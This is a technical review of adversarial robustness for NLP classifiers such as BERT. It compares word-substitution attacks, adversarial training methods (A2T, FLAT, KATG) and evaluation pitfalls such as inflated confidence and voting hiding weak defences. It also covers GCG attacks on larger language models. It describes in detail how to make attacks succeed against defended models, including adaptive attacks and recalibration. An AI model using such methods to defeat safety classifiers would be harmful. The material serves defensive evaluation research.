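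### Choosing the test attack

The simplest protocol uses the same attack for training and testing. The developer trains a classifier on altered texts from attack A, then compares A's success against it with A's success against a normally trained classifier. In the A2T experiments, the attack was allowed 200 queries per text during training and 2,000 during testing, so it searched the same permitted texts more thoroughly in the test.

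Poor results against the training attack show conclusively that the training failed to defend against it. Good results are weaker evidence of robustness, because the classifier may have learned to make that attack's search fail while still misclassifying many of the texts that the substitution rules permit. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* calls such gains "hardly surprising", and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness.

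The second protocol trains a classifier on one attack and tests it on others. In the same experiments, classifiers trained with A2T were tested against TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO, which were allowed 5,000 queries each. This shows whether the benefit extends beyond the training attack, but not why an attack still succeeds, because each of the four differs from A2T in several ways at once. TextFooler uses the same synonym source as A2T but a different sentence filter, word ranking and query limit. The other three also take their replacement words from different sources.

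TextAttack's interchangeable parts make it practical to separate these causes by changing one component at a time. A tester could first replace A2T's search with a slower one while keeping its synonyms and filters, then restore the original search and take synonyms from WordNet instead of embeddings. Extra successes in the first test would come from texts that the training should have covered, while those in the second could come from texts outside its threat model.

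A third protocol leaves a whole family of attacks out of training. For example, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MR sentences with misspellings generated by the DeepWordBug attack. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler, which swaps whole words for synonyms, rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%. Because the training included no synonym attacks, this is a much harder test than replacing one synonym attack with another.

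The result depends on how the tester groups attacks into families. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, trained detectors on DeepWordBug, a stricter version of TextFooler, and TREPAT, which rephrases passages with a large language model. They held out ExplainDrive, which uses an explanation method to find the most important words and then makes changes at several levels. On a set of tweets containing rumours, the attack success rate against their own detector was 10.6% for the three known attacks and 13.2% for ExplainDrive. The difference is small, but the detector had already trained on edits to characters, words and sentences. Because ExplainDrive was the only attack that combines levels, holding it out tests whether protection extends to combinations, but not how the detector would perform against a level of editing omitted from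 training.

Leaving out each family in turn would give a fuller picture, though still only of families that somebody has already thought of.

### Combining the results of several attacks

A tester who uses several attacks also has to decide how to combine the scores. Wang and Lin average the relative fall in accuracy over their attacks. An average can hide a serious weakness, since an attacker can use whichever attack works best. Chai and colleagues therefore report the highest success rate among four attacks. One of their detectors has a large language model write several paraphrases of each post and then averages BERT's predictions for all the versions. The success rates against this detector were 16.0%, 16.4%, 23.3% and 31.9%, so they report 31.9%.

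An attacker can also try all four attacks on the same post. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a text as safe only if it withstands every attack:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{a} \; \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where $a$ runs over the attacks, $a(x_i)$ is the altered text that an attack produces from text $i$, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the four attacks on the paraphrasing detector always succeeded on the same posts, trying them all would still beat it on 31.9%. If they never succeeded on the same post, the figure would be 87.6%. Carlini and colleagues note that the single strongest attack often comes very close to this combined measure in practice, but they were writing mainly about images. For text, the developers of OASIS based their attack on the observation that different attacks succeed on different texts.

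### Old altered texts and fresh attacks

A tester can use less computation by reusing altered texts that fooled an older classifier instead of attacking the new one. In this kind of test, the A2T-trained BERT scored 94% on stored TextFooler texts from IMDB, although a fresh TextFooler attack fooled it on 66% of reviews.

The contrast was even greater on Yelp. The A2T-trained BERT appeared much improved on the old TextFooler texts, classifying 87% of them correctly, but a new attack succeeded on 57.9% of reviews, slightly more than the 55.9% for the ordinarily trained BERT.

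Replaying old texts makes the new classifier look more robust than it is. Every text in the collection fooled the old classifier, so the old classifier scores 0% by construction and almost any other model will do better. A second BERT with ordinary training but a different random starting point would probably get some of them right too, so its score would be a fairer baseline than 0%.

Replay is still informative when the new classifier does badly, because each old text that fools it is a real failure. Replay also simulates an attacker who can practise on a similar model but cannot query the real one. Carlini and colleagues recommend such transfer attacks as an additional check, using a practice model as close as possible to the defended one.

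Papers do not always make clear which kind of test they ran. Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the detector's details. But when comparing known and new attacks, they describe one altered test set for each condition and evaluate all the detectors on it. If they generated those texts only once, the comparison measures how well each detector handles texts aimed at another model, and attacking each detector directly could well succeed more often.

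### When extreme confidence hides the signal

Even a fresh attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. TextFooler and similar attacks try replacing a word and check whether the probability of the correct label falls. Raina and colleagues showed that this search can fail simply because the classifier assigns extremely high probability to every answer it gives.

A classifier first computes a raw score $l_y$, called a logit, for each label $y$, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

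$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,l_y/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,l_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 4, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. A replacement that cuts the lead to 3 lowers the probability to 95.3%, so the attacker keeps it and looks for another. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 40 and 30, and single-precision arithmetic rounds both probabilities to exactly 1, so the attacker can no longer tell the useful replacement from a useless one. The label still flips when the lead drops below zero, so the same altered texts fool the classifier at both temperatures, but they are harder to find at 0.1.

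Raina and colleagues ran this experiment with DeBERTa on MR. The ordinary classifier had 17.82% accuracy under TextFooler. Lowering the temperature made the classifier overconfident and raised its accuracy to 54.35%, without changing its answer to any text. They then acted as the attacker and chose a new temperature that best fit the probabilities to a set of labelled validation texts. They ran TextFooler on this rescaled copy and submitted the resulting texts to the overconfident classifier. Its accuracy fell back to 17.82%.

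Developers can produce the same effect by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that had shown promise on images, appeared to triple accuracy under attack. Raina and colleagues traced the apparent gain to a step that normalises gradients during training. As a side effect, this step makes the classifier's confidence in its predictions extremely high, averaging 99.97% on unaltered sentences, compared with 97.08% for the ordinary classifier. Adding the step to ordinary training, without adversarial training, produced most of the apparent gain.

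| DeBERTa on MR, accuracy under TextFooler | Attacked as it stands | Attacked after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | – |
| Same classifier, confidence inflated | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% |

Extreme underconfidence also obscures the signal, though less effectively. A version that gave every label a probability of almost exactly 50% had 20.98% accuracy under TextFooler. Simple recalibration did not help the attacker here, but searching directly for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage brought accuracy back down to 17.82%.

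Recalibration requires access to the logits. A tester without them can generate altered texts by attacking an ordinary classifier, then try them on the model being tested. Raina and colleagues found that this lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but less than recalibration did. The tester can also use an attack that relies only on the predicted label. The model's confidence doesn't affect such an attack, but it needs many more queries.

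The problem also affects one of the remedies. Raina and colleagues propose training at a high temperature, which pulls the probabilities together, so the network learns logits that are further apart. These larger gaps make the classifier overconfident when it runs at the normal temperature. They therefore recalibrated before testing, and found that training at a temperature of 200 raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% on MR. Wang and Lin used a temperature of 10 and measured a rise from 9.9% to 47.8% on the same dataset. The two studies used different versions of DeBERTa, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Wang and Lin's main text describes no recalibration at test time, so some of their larger gain may be illusory.

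### When voting hides the signal

SAFER classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonym replacements, and combines the results. Li and colleagues compared two ways of combining them, using 100 copies of each AG News item. Averaging the logits gave 31.8% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Counting each copy's predicted label as one vote, and using the share of votes as the probability, gave 78.6%. Accuracy without an attack was 94.3% with both methods. An undefended BERT had 19.1% accuracy under attack.

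A replacement can lower the probability of the correct label without changing the vote. For example, if every copy gives the correct label a probability of 95% and a replacement lowers this to 70%, the average falls by 25 points, but the vote stays at 100 to 0. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker who finds no replacement that lowers the score gives up on that word and moves on.

Results for RanMASK, a related method that hides random words instead of replacing them, fit this explanation. With 5% of the words hidden, the copies are nearly identical and tend to get the same label. Accuracy under TextFooler was then 68.6% with voting and 21.5% with averaging. With 90% hidden, the copies differ much more, so an attacker's word replacement should shift the vote more easily. The gap shrank to 10 points, with 47.9% for voting and 37.9% for averaging.

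The evidence against voting is weaker than the evidence against inflated confidence. Changing the temperature never changes the predicted label, so any gain in measured robustness from it must be false. A majority vote can differ from an average, so SAFER with voting and SAFER with averaging are different classifiers, and some of the 46.8-point gap between them may be real. Testing both with an attack that does not depend on the vote share would show how much. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that the literature had no effective attack on voting, and recommended averaging when comparing defences.

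### Held-out attacks that everyone knows

Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark still relied on TextFooler, from 2019, and TextBugger, a 2018 attack that mixes misspellings with word replacements. They explain that TextAttack and OpenAttack, two widely used libraries, include no attacks developed after 2020. Chai and colleagues, however, used two attacks published in 2025.

A developer can leave a well-known attack out of the training data and still use it to guide the design of the defence. Raina and colleagues call an attack "unseen" if adversarial training did not use its altered texts. By that definition, every word-substitution attack is unseen for a method that perturbs only embeddings, even if the developer has tested each version against TextFooler.

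FreeLB++, an embedding-space method that Li and colleagues developed for their benchmark, shows how this can happen. They varied the number of steps used to perturb the embeddings and measured accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, the three attacks the benchmark uses to compare defences. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps, the number used for the benchmark's AG News results. FreeLB++ never trained on the altered texts, but the attacks seem to have influenced its number of steps. Other defences in the comparison kept the settings from their original papers.

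Selection can also happen across a whole field. If researchers try many ideas and publish those that do well against TextFooler, the published defences will tend to suit TextFooler, even if no developer tuned a defence to it. A stricter test would keep an attack out of tuning as well as training, and use it only once the defence is final. An attack written after the developer settled on the design would be better still.

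### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, and call tests with unmodified attacks "of very limited utility". Researchers tuned existing attacks on existing classifiers, so an attack may fail on a new defence because of a fault in the attack that the attacker could correct. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and ask what could defeat it.

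Recalibrating an overconfident classifier is an adaptive attack. It keeps TextFooler's synonyms, filters and search, and changes only the score that guides the search. It permits no new texts, so it can be a foreseen attack in the strict sense. For a defence that randomises its inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest first holding the random choices constant and checking that the attack succeeds. The tester then restores the randomness and looks for altered texts that fool the classifier across many random draws. Against SAFER, this would mean choosing replacements for their average effect on the randomised copies of the text, then submitting the finished text to the voting version.

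Chai and colleagues give their attackers full knowledge of the detector, but the four published attacks they use are not adaptive, because none was designed to beat a paraphrasing defence. An adaptive attacker would generate paraphrases, as the defence does, and keep only the changes that still mislead the detector after paraphrasing.

Some simple checks can reveal a broken attack. Allowing more replacements per word, or more changed words, should never lower the success rate, since every text permitted before is still permitted. Doubling the number of queries should make little difference if the search has already converged. With no limits, any attack should eventually reach 100% success, because the attacker can replace a positive review with a negative one. Li and colleagues ran the first of these checks on an undefended BERT when they set their limits. The check is more important on a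 defended classifier, where the signal the attack usually relies on may be missing.

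## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Training a classifier on altered texts from one word-substitution attack usually makes it somewhat harder for other attacks to fool, but researchers disagree about how much. In *KATG* (2022), Shen, Li and Chen argue that a classifier trained on attack A resists A but remains vulnerable to attack B, because A's changes are not general enough to cover B's. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), Jin Yong Yoo and Yanjun Qi introduce A2T and conclude that training on one attack that takes little computation also protects against several others. Both sides experiment mostly on models of BERT's size or smaller, and their results differ less than the conclusions they draw.

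### How A2T makes training affordable

A2T ranks words with a gradient instead of deleting them one by one. The score of a word is

$$I(w_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i}\, \ell_\theta(x, y) \rVert_1,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of word $w_i$. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the embedding changes, and the norm adds up the sizes of these rates. A 215-word review takes 215 runs of the network to rank by deletion, but only one forward and one backward pass to rank by gradient. This requires access to the network's internals, which the developer has.

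A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, but replacing the word is a larger change, so the gradient ranking only estimates which words matter. Like TextFooler, A2T then tries actual replacements in ranked order. When Yoo and Qi replaced only TextFooler's ranking method with the gradient ranking, its running time roughly halved, which is three quarters of A2T's total reduction. A2T's smaller sentence encoder is DistilBERT, a compressed BERT that needs about a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder.

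Training begins with one ordinary epoch, followed by three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, A2T attacks the current classifier until the number of altered texts that fool it reaches 20% of the training set, or 4,000 for the 20,000 IMDB reviews. Collecting more than 20% did not make the IMDB classifier more robust. If the attack succeeds too rarely, the developer runs out of training texts before reaching the target. This may well have happened on MR, where A2T fooled even an ordinarily trained BERT on only 20.9% of test sentences.

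A2T-MLM, a variant of A2T, takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for a hidden word instead of from counter-fitted embeddings. Both versions use the same search and sentence check, but A2T also requires a minimum similarity between the original word and its replacement. Comparing the two therefore nearly isolates the effect of the replacement source.

### Training on the right source and the wrong one

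Yoo and Qi trained BERT with each version and attacked it with both. Besides the three review datasets, they used SNLI, in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The last column below compares the improvement from training on the other version with that from training on the test attack.

| Data | Test attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, trained on the same attack | Success, trained on the other version | Share of the improvement |
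|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 34.5% | 28% |
| IMDB | A2T-MLM | 76.6% | 48.3% | 61.7% | 53% |
| MR | A2T | 20.9% | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26% |
| MR | A2T-MLM | 37.7% | 24.7% | 33.2% | 35% |
| Yelp | A2T | 25.4% | 11.5% | 21.0% | 32% |
| Yelp | A2T-MLM | 47.1% | 27.9% | 42.5% | 24% |
| SNLI | A2T | 53.3% | 15.6% | 47.2% | 16% |
| SNLI | A2T-MLM | 77.9% | 37.1% | 76.7% | 3% |

Training on one version of the attack always helped against the other, but usually no more than a third as much as training on that other version did. Even a large improvement against the training attack may barely carry over. On SNLI, A2T training cut A2T's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%, but the variant's only from 77.9% to 76.7%.

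On IMDB, some of the protection doesn't require training on an attack. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on harmless rewrites of the training texts, using about as many rewrites as adversarial examples. One rewriting method, SSMBA, blanks out some words and has a language model fill them in. It cut A2T's success rate on IMDB to 29.5%, slightly lower than training on A2T-MLM did, and A2T-MLM's to 59.6%, slightly lower than training on A2T did. On the other three datasets, training on one attack protected against the other better than SSMBA or a second rewriting method, translation into German and back, but its lead over the better of the two never exceeded three points.

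### A2T against published attacks

Yoo and Qi then tested the trained classifiers against four attacks from other papers. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training.

| Test attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
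| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

They repeated the test with A2T-MLM training, and with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. Attack success fell in 59 of the 64 combinations. This is good evidence that training on one attack tends to help against others, but many of the improvements are tiny. For the A2T-trained BERT, the average fall across the four attacks was 19 points on IMDB, 4 on Yelp and about 3 on MR and SNLI. Each test used 1,000 texts, so a change of a point or two, such as TextFooler's rise on Yelp, could be chance.

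A2T also limited the training attack much more tightly than the test attacks. The comparison with TextFooler is the simplest because both attacks take replacement words from the same counter-fitted embeddings.

| Limit | A2T during training | TextFooler in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 20 | 50 |
| Minimum word similarity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.9, by DistilBERT | About 0.84, by the Universal Sentence Encoder |
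| Share of words changed | At most 10% | No cap |
| Queries per text | 200 | 5,000 |

TextFooler's word lists contain A2T's and add looser synonyms, so TextFooler is an unforeseen attack. A2T's limit of 200 queries also restricts what it finds within its own lists. If all 20 candidates for each word pass the filters, the queries cover only ten words. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) later compared the two attacks against the same BERT classifier. A2T was much milder, succeeding on 25.4% of texts compared with 66.7% for TextFooler.

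A2T's cap on changed words may help explain why training worked so well on IMDB. The cap allows two changes in a 20-word sentence but 21 in an IMDB review of average length. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews on average. Many of its altered reviews would therefore have met the cap. But Yelp reviews are long too, and training did nothing to stop TextFooler on them.

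PSO's success fell most, even though it takes its words from HowNet, a source that A2T never used. Yoo and Qi call the results for PSO and PWWS "especially surprising", but the query limit may explain PSO's fall. Its particle swarm search can use over 20,000 queries per text but was limited to 5,000 here. It fooled the ordinary BERT on IMDB only about half as often as TextFooler did, despite having longer word lists, so it probably ran out of queries on many reviews. A defence that only slowed the search would then look very effective. On the shorter texts of MR and SNLI, where the swarm needs fewer queries, PSO's success fell by only 8.4 and 3.0 points.

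PWWS gives better evidence of real transfer. It uses a greedy search that needs far fewer queries, and it takes its replacements from WordNet. Its success rate on IMDB still fell by 16.6 points, almost as much as TextFooler's.

A2T-MLM training, which takes its replacement words from BERT as the BAE attack does, protected against BAE better than A2T training did in seven of eight comparisons. Its effects on other attacks were erratic. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, while its success rate against RoBERTa on IMDB fell from 95.2% to 72.9%, a larger drop than A2T training produced. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of A2T-MLM's replacements change the meaning of the text. If so, training on them teaches the classifier some wrong labels.

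They also looked inside the network for a reason that protection would transfer. BERT condenses each text into a single vector before choosing a label. After A2T training, the vector of an altered text was closer to that of the original for all six attacks they measured. However, they used stored texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT, and any other model would probably look better on those texts.

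### FLAT: teaching the classifier which words matter

While A2T changes which altered texts the classifier is trained on, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, changed what the classifier learns from them. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the classifier to give the original and the altered text the same correct label. A classifier can do this while relying on "clever" to label a review positive and on "cinema" to label its altered version positive. Since "cinema" doesn't indicate whether a film is good, the next substitution may well fool the classifier.

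Their method, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), gives every word $w$ a global importance $\phi_w$ between 0 and 1, which is the same in every sentence. A small network computes this importance from the word's embedding. During training, FLAT draws a random mask $W$ that keeps each word with probability $\phi_w$ and blanks it otherwise, so the classifier has to rely on words of high importance. After training, FLAT multiplies each word's embedding by its importance instead of drawing a mask.

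For an original text $x$, its altered version $x'$ and their shared label $y$, the training objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(W \odot x,\, y) - \beta H(W)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(W' \odot x',\, y) - \beta H(W')\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{i:\, w_i \neq w'_i} \big|\phi_{w_i} - \phi_{w'_i}\big|.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask multiplies each word's embedding by 1 or 0. $H$ is the entropy of the mask, which is highest when every word has an importance of 0.5. Subtracting it keeps the importance of most words near 0.5, so that only words that help the predictions get an importance close to 1. The final sum penalises any difference in importance between each replaced word and its substitute. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of these two terms.

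Suppose "fantastic" has an importance of 0.95 and its substitute "marvelous" has 0.55. The classifier then receives "marvelous" at little more than half strength and may base its answer on something else. The penalty for this pair is 0.40, and training reduces it by bringing the two values closer. Because a word has the same importance in every text, a correction learned from one review applies wherever "marvelous" appears.

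Chen and Ji expect the method to help against new attacks that use the same substitute words in other contexts. Its limit is that a word the training attack never used gets no direct correction, though it may benefit if its embedding resembles that of a corrected word. Two words can also be equally important without meaning the same thing. "Good" and "bad" both matter in a review, but the classifier still has to learn from the labels which is positive and which is negative.

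Chen and Ji generated new altered texts three to five times during training, and used the same number of rounds for ordinary adversarial training. They trained models on SST2 against TextFooler, then tested them against six attacks not used in training. Gene and IGA are genetic attacks that use neighbouring word vectors, and IGA may change the same position more than once. CLARE takes its replacements from RoBERTa's predictions. The table gives BERT's accuracy under each attack.

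| Test attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on TextFooler | FLAT on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (training attack) | 4.72% | 5.60% | 12.41% |
| PWWS | 11.70% | 13.01% | 15.93% |
| Gene | 32.24% | 34.49% | 35.31% |
| IGA | 9.72% | 10.87% | 15.93% |
| PSO | 6.26% | 6.64% | 9.50% |
| CLARE | 0.86% | 1.04% | 5.29% |
| BAE | 35.31% | 36.74% | 37.56% |

FLAT came first in every row, beating ordinary training by 2 to 6 points on the held-out attacks, but the classifiers were still weak. Under CLARE, BERT trained with FLAT got about 95% of sentences wrong.

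On SST2, ordinary adversarial training gave BERT almost no robustness to transfer, so its small gains against held-out attacks can't reflect a failure of transfer. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy under TextFooler itself by only 0.88 points, or 16 of the 1,821 test sentences, and the gains against four of the six held-out attacks were larger. On IMDB, the same training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.84% to 23.28%. A held-out test on IMDB would have been much more informative, but Chen and Ji ran theirs only on SST2, the dataset on which ordinary adversarial training had helped BERT least.

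They also trained classifiers on PWWS, which allows a comparison between training on the attack used in testing and training on a different one. They used four architectures: BERT, DeBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. Ordinary adversarial training raised SST2 accuracy under PWWS by an average of 3.8 points when it used PWWS and 2.2 points when it used TextFooler. Training on TextFooler therefore gave more than half the benefit of training on PWWS, but both gains were small. With FLAT, BERT's accuracy under PWWS was slightly higher after training on TextFooler (15.93%) than after training on PWWS (14.61%).

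The largest gains in the study are the hardest to believe. The convolutional network reached 42.56% accuracy under PWWS after FLAT training on TextFooler, but only 14.83% after FLAT training on PWWS itself. It would be strange if training on the same attack used in the test made the defence so much worse. According to the appendix of *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji tuned the settings by hand for each model and ran each experiment once, so luck or tuning could account for much of the gap. The attack's search may also have failed against that one network, and Raina and colleagues did not publish their recalibration check until two years later.

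An experiment with parts of FLAT removed gives a sense of the noise. The recurrent network's accuracy under TextFooler was 17.76% with the full method, 9.99% without the penalty on differences in importance, and 8.35% without both the penalty and the entropy term. Without the entropy term, all the masks stay close to 1, so the last version should behave almost like ordinary adversarial training, but ordinary adversarial training scored 12.36%. This four-point difference between two nearly identical methods is as large as most of FLAT's gains for BERT against held-out attacks.

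Chen and Ji also tried giving similar words the same importance from the start, by sorting the vocabulary into groups. A convolutional network trained this way on AG News had less than 2% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 8.74% for the ordinary version. This suggests that synonym groups alone can't replace adversarial examples, although these groups were very coarse, averaging over 400 words each (50 groups for about 21,800 words).

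### Is the protection specific to the attack?

Shen and colleagues tested whether training against one attack protects against others, using small convolutional networks trained on SST-2. For each of five attacks, they collected 1,000 altered sentences that fooled an ordinary classifier, added half to the training data and kept half for testing. They then tested each trained classifier on the test sentences from the other four attacks.

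The classifier trained on TextFooler correctly labelled 80.6% of the sentences from NL-adv, a genetic word-substitution attack, and 76.7% of those from Lex-AT, which takes replacements from WordNet. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 80.0%. It therefore handled stored texts from other word-substitution attacks about as well as normal ones, the opposite of what we would expect if protection were specific to the training attack. These texts were replayed, not generated against the trained classifier, so a new attack on it would do better. The study also left out the results for TextFooler itself, so readers can't tell how much protection was lost by switching attacks.

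The same classifier did much worse on sentences from two attacks that use a neural network to write a new sentence, scoring 55.2% on CAT-Gen and 54.0% on KATG. The classifiers trained on NL-adv and Lex-AT also scored higher on other word-substitution attacks (78.2% to 84.0%) than on generated sentences (53.4% to 63.4%). In these tests, adversarial training protected much better against other attacks of the same kind than against attacks of a different kind. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* calls a similar pattern in its spam filter "class-bounded".

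KATG, Shen and colleagues' own method, is meant to cover more kinds of attack at once. Its generator takes a sentence with one label and rewrites it with words that the training data associates with another label. If "Blackberry" appears mostly in negative product reviews, the generator may put it into a positive one. The classifier trained on these sentences scored between 82.3% and 86.9% against each of the other four attacks. Part of its advantage may come from more varied training sentences, since a generator can alter many words that have no synonyms.

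Training on TextFooler protected BERT less against two other attacks than it protected a convolutional network. The test texts came from AG News, and the genetic attack and PWWS had altered them to fool an ordinary classifier. Training on TextFooler raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 36.0% to 48.9% on texts from the genetic attack and from 37.5% to 46.7% on texts from PWWS. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 60.3% on the genetic attack's texts and from 68.0% to 72.4% on those from PWWS.

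*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) also supports the view that protection is specific to the attack used in training. Of the methods it compared, training on altered texts resisted attacks best and embedding-space training worst. The paper attributes this to the fact that only training on texts lets the developer match the training examples to the test attack. If so, training on texts would lose some of its apparent advantage against a different attack.

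Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the strongest transfer, in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. They accept that ordinary adversarial training generalises poorly to new attacks, and train a detector of machine-written text together with an adversary that replaces important words. Both learn in the same training step, so the detector is trained on easy examples first and harder ones later. Attacks on the detector, including paraphrasing and other edits, had an average success rate of 5.53%. The rate for the best competing defence was only 0.67 points higher, so joint training can't fully explain the result.

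Transfer may also be unusually easy in their task. The attacker alters only machine-written texts, because human-written ones need no disguise. A detector can therefore learn to treat odd word choices as evidence of machine writing, whichever attack produced them. A sentiment classifier can't rely on this, because an attacker may alter both positive and negative reviews.

In most of the experiments, training on word substitutions also protected against attacks that use other synonym sources, so on balance "attack-specific" is too strong a description. The protection was substantial on IMDB. But the evidence for transfer is largely that attacks succeeded less often, and the reduction was often too small to make much practical difference. After A2T training, for example, TextFooler still fooled BERT on more than 90% of MR sentences.

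### Larger language models

Tests of large language models as classifiers have mostly used attacks that add text instead of replacing words. Wang and Lin left such models out of their 2025 benchmark because Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B were less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts. That reason doesn't apply to every large model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters as classifiers, and the largest ones labelled over 95% of IMDB reviews correctly.

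Howe and colleagues trained these classifiers on GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to append to a text. In each round, they attacked the current model and added 200 new examples to a pool of adversarial examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, so these models had far more robustness that could transfer to other attacks than BERT had on SST2.

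Much of the protection transferred to BEAST, an attack that appends 25 tokens, choosing them one by one without gradients. The training attack added only ten tokens, so BEAST was unforeseen, yet training still protected models of every size. Howe and colleagues stress that BEAST is weaker than the training attack. They also tried the reverse, training on a weaker attack (random tokens) and testing on a stronger one (GCG). GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

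This fits the poor results of training with A2T, a mild attack, against TextFooler. But attack strength can't be the whole explanation, because training BERT on TextFooler did little against BAE on SST2, although BAE is weaker.

Protection also depended on where the attacker inserted the tokens. With tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small models kept much less. With tokens at the start, training on suffixes did not reliably protect any model. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, had more success with a defence that perturbs the vectors inside the network. They applied it only to the last tokens of the text, but it also helped against attacks at the start and in the middle.

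Word swaps have begun to reappear in work on larger systems. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) includes replacements generated by a masked language model among its attacks, and studies whether training on one family of attacks protects against the others. It tests search engines' ranking models and the reward models that score texts during chatbot training. An attacker of these models tries to raise a text's score, which may require different changes from those that flip a classifier's label.

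## What does a defender gain by knowing the attacker's synonyms?

Several defences start from a list of synonyms for each word and try to make the classifier correct on every combination the list allows, so the defender does not have to train on any particular attack. The attacker's search method then matters much less, but which words the attacker uses matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues switched three such defences from a different synonym list to the attacker's own, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose by 11 to 16 points.

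The simplest way to use a synonym list is to give all synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping one for another doesn't change the classifier's output. But synonyms of synonyms then join the same group, until it contains words as different as "good" and "terrible". Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tested this grouping on IMDB and got 71.3% accuracy with or without an attack. Their own defence, ASCC, reached 82.5% on unaltered reviews and 79.0% under a genetic attack. ASCC and the other defences below therefore keep the embeddings distinct.

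### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates how far any choice of synonyms could move the classifier's output. Jia and colleagues adapted it to text in 2019. For each word, they find the smallest box containing the embeddings of all its permitted replacements by recording the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and that the list allows "marvelous" and "terrific" in place of "fantastic". One neuron in the first layer computes $z = 2v_1 - v_2$. The numbers are invented.

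| Word | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fantastic | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| marvelous | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| terrific | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The first coordinate ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6. The highest possible $z$ combines the highest $v_1$, which has a positive weight, with the lowest $v_2$, which has a negative one. The lowest possible $z$ does the opposite:

$$z_{\max} = 2(1.0) - 0.2 = 1.8, \qquad z_{\min} = 2(0.6) - 0.6 = 0.6.$$

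The next layer takes the interval from 0.6 to 1.8 as input and produces its own interval, and so on up to the loss. If even the worst possible output gives the right label, no combination of synonyms can change the answer.

The lower bound of 0.6 is too low, since it takes $v_1$ from "terrific" and $v_2$ from "marvelous", and no word has both values. If the classifier called a word positive whenever $z$ exceeded 0.7, it would get all three words right, but the bounds couldn't prove it. This slack builds up from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no interval-bound result for BERT because the interval grows exponentially with the network's depth and becomes useless.

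Training can make the bounds much tighter. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and its upper bound, starting with small boxes and expanding them to full size. They also passed the word embeddings through an extra trainable layer, which learned to arrange synonyms so that a box fitted them closely. Without that layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

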